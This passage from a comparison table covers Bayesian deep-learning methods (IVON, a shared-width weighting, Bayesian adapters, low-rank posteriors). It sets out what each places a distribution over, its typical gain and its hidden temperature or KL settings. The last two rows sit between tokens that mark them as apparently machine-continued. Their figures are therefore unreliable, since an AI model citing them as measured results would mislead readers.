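| IVON | A Gaussian for every weight | Little in large networks | $T = 1$ in name, but narrow starting widths persist |
| Harvey and colleagues' weighting | One shared Gaussian width | Usually small | None hidden: $T = N/D$, often below 0.01 |
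| Bayesian adapters | A distribution over a few added weights | From almost none to about three points of accuracy on average | Fixed pretrained weights, and in some methods an adjustable KL weight or noise level |
| Low-rank posterior | Gaussians over two thin factors | Depends on the rank | An adjustable KL weight |
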